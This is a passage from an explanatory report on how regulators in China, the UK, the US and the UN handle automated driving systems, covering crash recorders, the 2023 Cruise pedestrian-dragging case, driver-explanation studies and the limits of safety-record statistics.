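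China's mandatory national standard GB 44721:2026 covers systems that drive the car themselves, with or without a person ready to take over. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published it on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If the person fails to take over when needed, the car must bring itself to a low-risk state.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has planned to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help enable deployment in the UK.

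In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. The road safety agency NHTSA began work on one in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* again promised such a standard in September. By law, the standard must be stated in objective terms. A test can measure whether a car stops for a pedestrian, but a requirement that a person can follow the model would be much harder to define.

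The United States voted for the global regulation, but the vote doesn't make it American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can give written notice if it finds it cannot.

### Recording a decision and explaining it

All these legal systems are much more specific about data than about explanations. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a requirement to fit a recorder for safety-relevant data, separate from the safety case and the duty to report incidents. In April 2026, the working group on recorders agreed to require visual images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China has a separate standard for such recorders,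 GB 44497-2024.

TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation* gives two questions the recorder should help answer, "what happened?" and "how did the ADS [automated driving system] respond?" Neither question covers why the system responded as it did. In the braking example, a recording could show the vehicle ahead, the shrinking gap and the moment of braking, but all of these could be the same whether the planner used closing speed or brake lights.

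American companies must also report certain crashes. From June 2025 to the end of the year, NHTSA received 517 reports about automated driving systems and 787 about driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency uses these reports to spot problems, but companies do not have to explain the model's reasoning in them.

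One proposal for Regulation 185 comes closer to requiring an explanation. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group want the car to tell the user promptly if it has abandoned a handover of control, and why. A message such as "You did not take the wheel in time" would satisfy this, and ordinary software could produce it without examining the planner's internal workings.

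### A Cruise taxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath.

In the recall report it filed with NHTSA that November, Cruise traced the second movement to its collision detection software. The software had classified the impact as coming from the side, so it made the car pull over out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that a side camera had shown the pedestrian's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

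The table compares these answers with what investigators could have learned from the same recordings, without intermediate outputs, if one end-to-end network had handled everything.

| Question | Answer from logs and module outputs | With one end-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| How did the car move? | it braked, stopped and drove on | the same |
| Did it register a collision? | yes, but as a side impact | open |
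| Why did it drive on? | its response to a side impact was to pull over | open |
| Did it detect the person underneath? | it detected her legs but did not track them | open, unless engineers train a detector on the network's features |
| Why did it not classify the legs? | module outputs alone do not show this | open |

The middle rows matter most for the repair. Cruise could recall 950 vehicles and change how the software responded after a collision. With a single network, engineers would probably have had to retrain it on similar crashes and then check that its other driving had not got worse. Investigators could use the readable hand-over to find the faulty part, but they still had to answer the harder question of why it failed.

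Logs are also of limited use to a regulator that doesn't receive a full account of the crash. Cruise's early crash reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A more transparent driving model would not have prevented the omission.

Regulators have begun to discuss the issues end-to-end systems raise. In an October 2026 paper for the UN working group, Japan raises concerns that it is hard to see how these systems make decisions, to reproduce those decisions, and to find root causes after a crash. It proposes that the group identify the issues, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. The group's deadline for draft proposals is January 2029.

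The ability to reproduce a decision may be the easiest of these to improve. Fourteen seconds of images let an investigator watch an event, but rerunning the planner also requires the exact software version, the full sensor input and any random numbers the model used. A company that kept all of this could change parts of the recorded scene and test whether the planner's decision changes, which would help an investigator more than a written explanation produced at the time.

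### What explanations do for drivers

Drivers can't study a log while travelling at 20 m/s. *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) tested short spoken messages on 64 people in a simulator with automatic braking. Messages that gave only the action, such as "the car is braking", led to poor driving. Messages that gave only the reason, such as "obstacle ahead", led to better driving, and people preferred them. Giving both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings.

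The timing of an explanation also matters. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) gave 32 people in a simulator explanations either before or after the car acted. Explanations given beforehand were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, with no difference in anxiety or workload. Higher trust doesn't necessarily improve safety, because an explanation can raise trust without making the car more reliable. Trust is useful only if it matches what the car can do.

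Explanations can also increase the driver's workload. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) tested three levels of explanation detail online with 340 people. Explaining what objects meant for the car produced the most trust, but people rated the mental workload higher. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) cite the same pattern in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, and also cite evidence that people prefer explanations only in critical situations.

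*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested mixed-reality displays with passengers on the road. Showing them what the car perceived improved their trust and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental load, even when the display gave no reasons for the car's actions. A passenger may be able to absorb such a display more easily than a driver who has to be ready to take over.

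Rakotonirainy and colleagues propose that the car explain only what the driver has missed. If the car slows for a pedestrian, a message may be vital to a driver who has not seen the pedestrian, but it only adds workload for one who has. The car would need to track the driver's gaze, and a driver can look at something without noticing it. The researchers have yet to test the whole scheme. They are also studying how 37 experienced drivers explain driving, to improve the wording of the messages.

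Errors in a car's explanations can lead people to trust its driving too little or too much. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives with correct or incorrect explanations. People rated the car's driving ability lower when the explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical. If people judge driving by the explanations, a fluent but unfaithful explanation could also make a poor planner seem competent.

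*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested 39 people in a simulator and found that specific explanations made them more anxious when these revealed perception errors. This anxiety may serve no purpose for a passenger who can't intervene, but it may be the right response for a driver who can, as it was for the safety driver whom the Concept-Wrapper Network made more cautious around a cyclist.

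### Should the safety record decide?

Critics can reasonably object that approval should not depend on any of this. Examiners license human drivers without examining how their brains work, and doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. If cars with a planner nobody can interpret injure far fewer people than human drivers do, keeping them off the road until someone can interpret it would cause avoidable injuries. Waymo's reported serious-injury crash rate, less than a tenth of the rate for human drivers, makes this argument hard to dismiss.

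Road testing works best for outcomes that are common enough to count. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers (1.09 per 100 million miles). A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would be expected to have 2.2 deaths over 200 million miles, but would still have an 11% chance of recording none.

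Software updates make the problem worse because engineers would have to repeat the drive after each one, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned. Suppose human drivers cause one serious injury per 5 million miles. A new version of the planner would need to drive about 15 million miles without causing one to show that it was no worse, and the company might release another version before then. Miles driven with the old version still provide some evidence if the change was small, but it is hard to tell how much retraining has changed a network's behaviour.

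The Cruise crash shows how a rare failure may not appear in a fleet's driving record. Cruise estimated that, before the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 5 million miles would have had a 61% to 95% chance of never encountering one. Investigators could easily describe the fault once they had the module outputs, but the miles driven before the crash would probably not have revealed it.

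Near misses are a partial solution because they are more common than crashes. A European Commission paper for the UN group tested warning measures on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash was compared with one stretch of normal driving, the crash could be identified from the distance to the vehicle ahead 88% of the time and from time to collision 83%. Regulators could monitor such measures after each update without inspecting the planner. But the measures would have given little warning of a car that drove on after a collision, and the recordings came from human drivers.

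The Netherlands has proposed regulating how companies manage AI, including their data, testing and changes, so that authorities don't have to approve a model again after every update. This would handle frequent updates better than a mileage record does, but it relies on auditors to notice gaps in a company's tests.

The safety record should be the main evidence about common crashes, because it measures the outcome directly. The case for readable parts is strongest for rare failures and new software, where the record covers too few miles to judge by. Even then, readable parts should count as evidence only if engineers can use them to find a failure or rule one out.

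### Which techniques serve which user

| Technique | Safety assessor | Crash investigator | Driver or passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps and altered scenes | suggest missing tests | test possible causes on a recording | too slow to interpret while driving |
| Sparse autoencoder | suggests missing tests | gives leads on internal causes | no direct use |
| Concept bottleneck | allows tests of each concept | shows which values set the decision | can help predict failures, despite false alarms |
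| Occupancy grid the planner must read | separates claims about perception and planning | helps locate the fault | shows where the car expects other road users |
| Objects or map from a side branch | say little about the planner | show what the features contained | can create misplaced trust |
| Written reasons | weak evidence | give leads to check | easy to read but a poor guide to the path |
| Equation with a capped correction | limits the acceleration for given inputs | separates the equation's share from the network's | little direct use |
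| Run-time rule check | supports a claim about unsafe commands, if perception is right | shows which rule intervened | can give a short, accurate reason for an intervention |
| Decision tree or short program | allows proofs about every input | shows the whole path from inputs to action | can supply a short reason, if the inputs are right |
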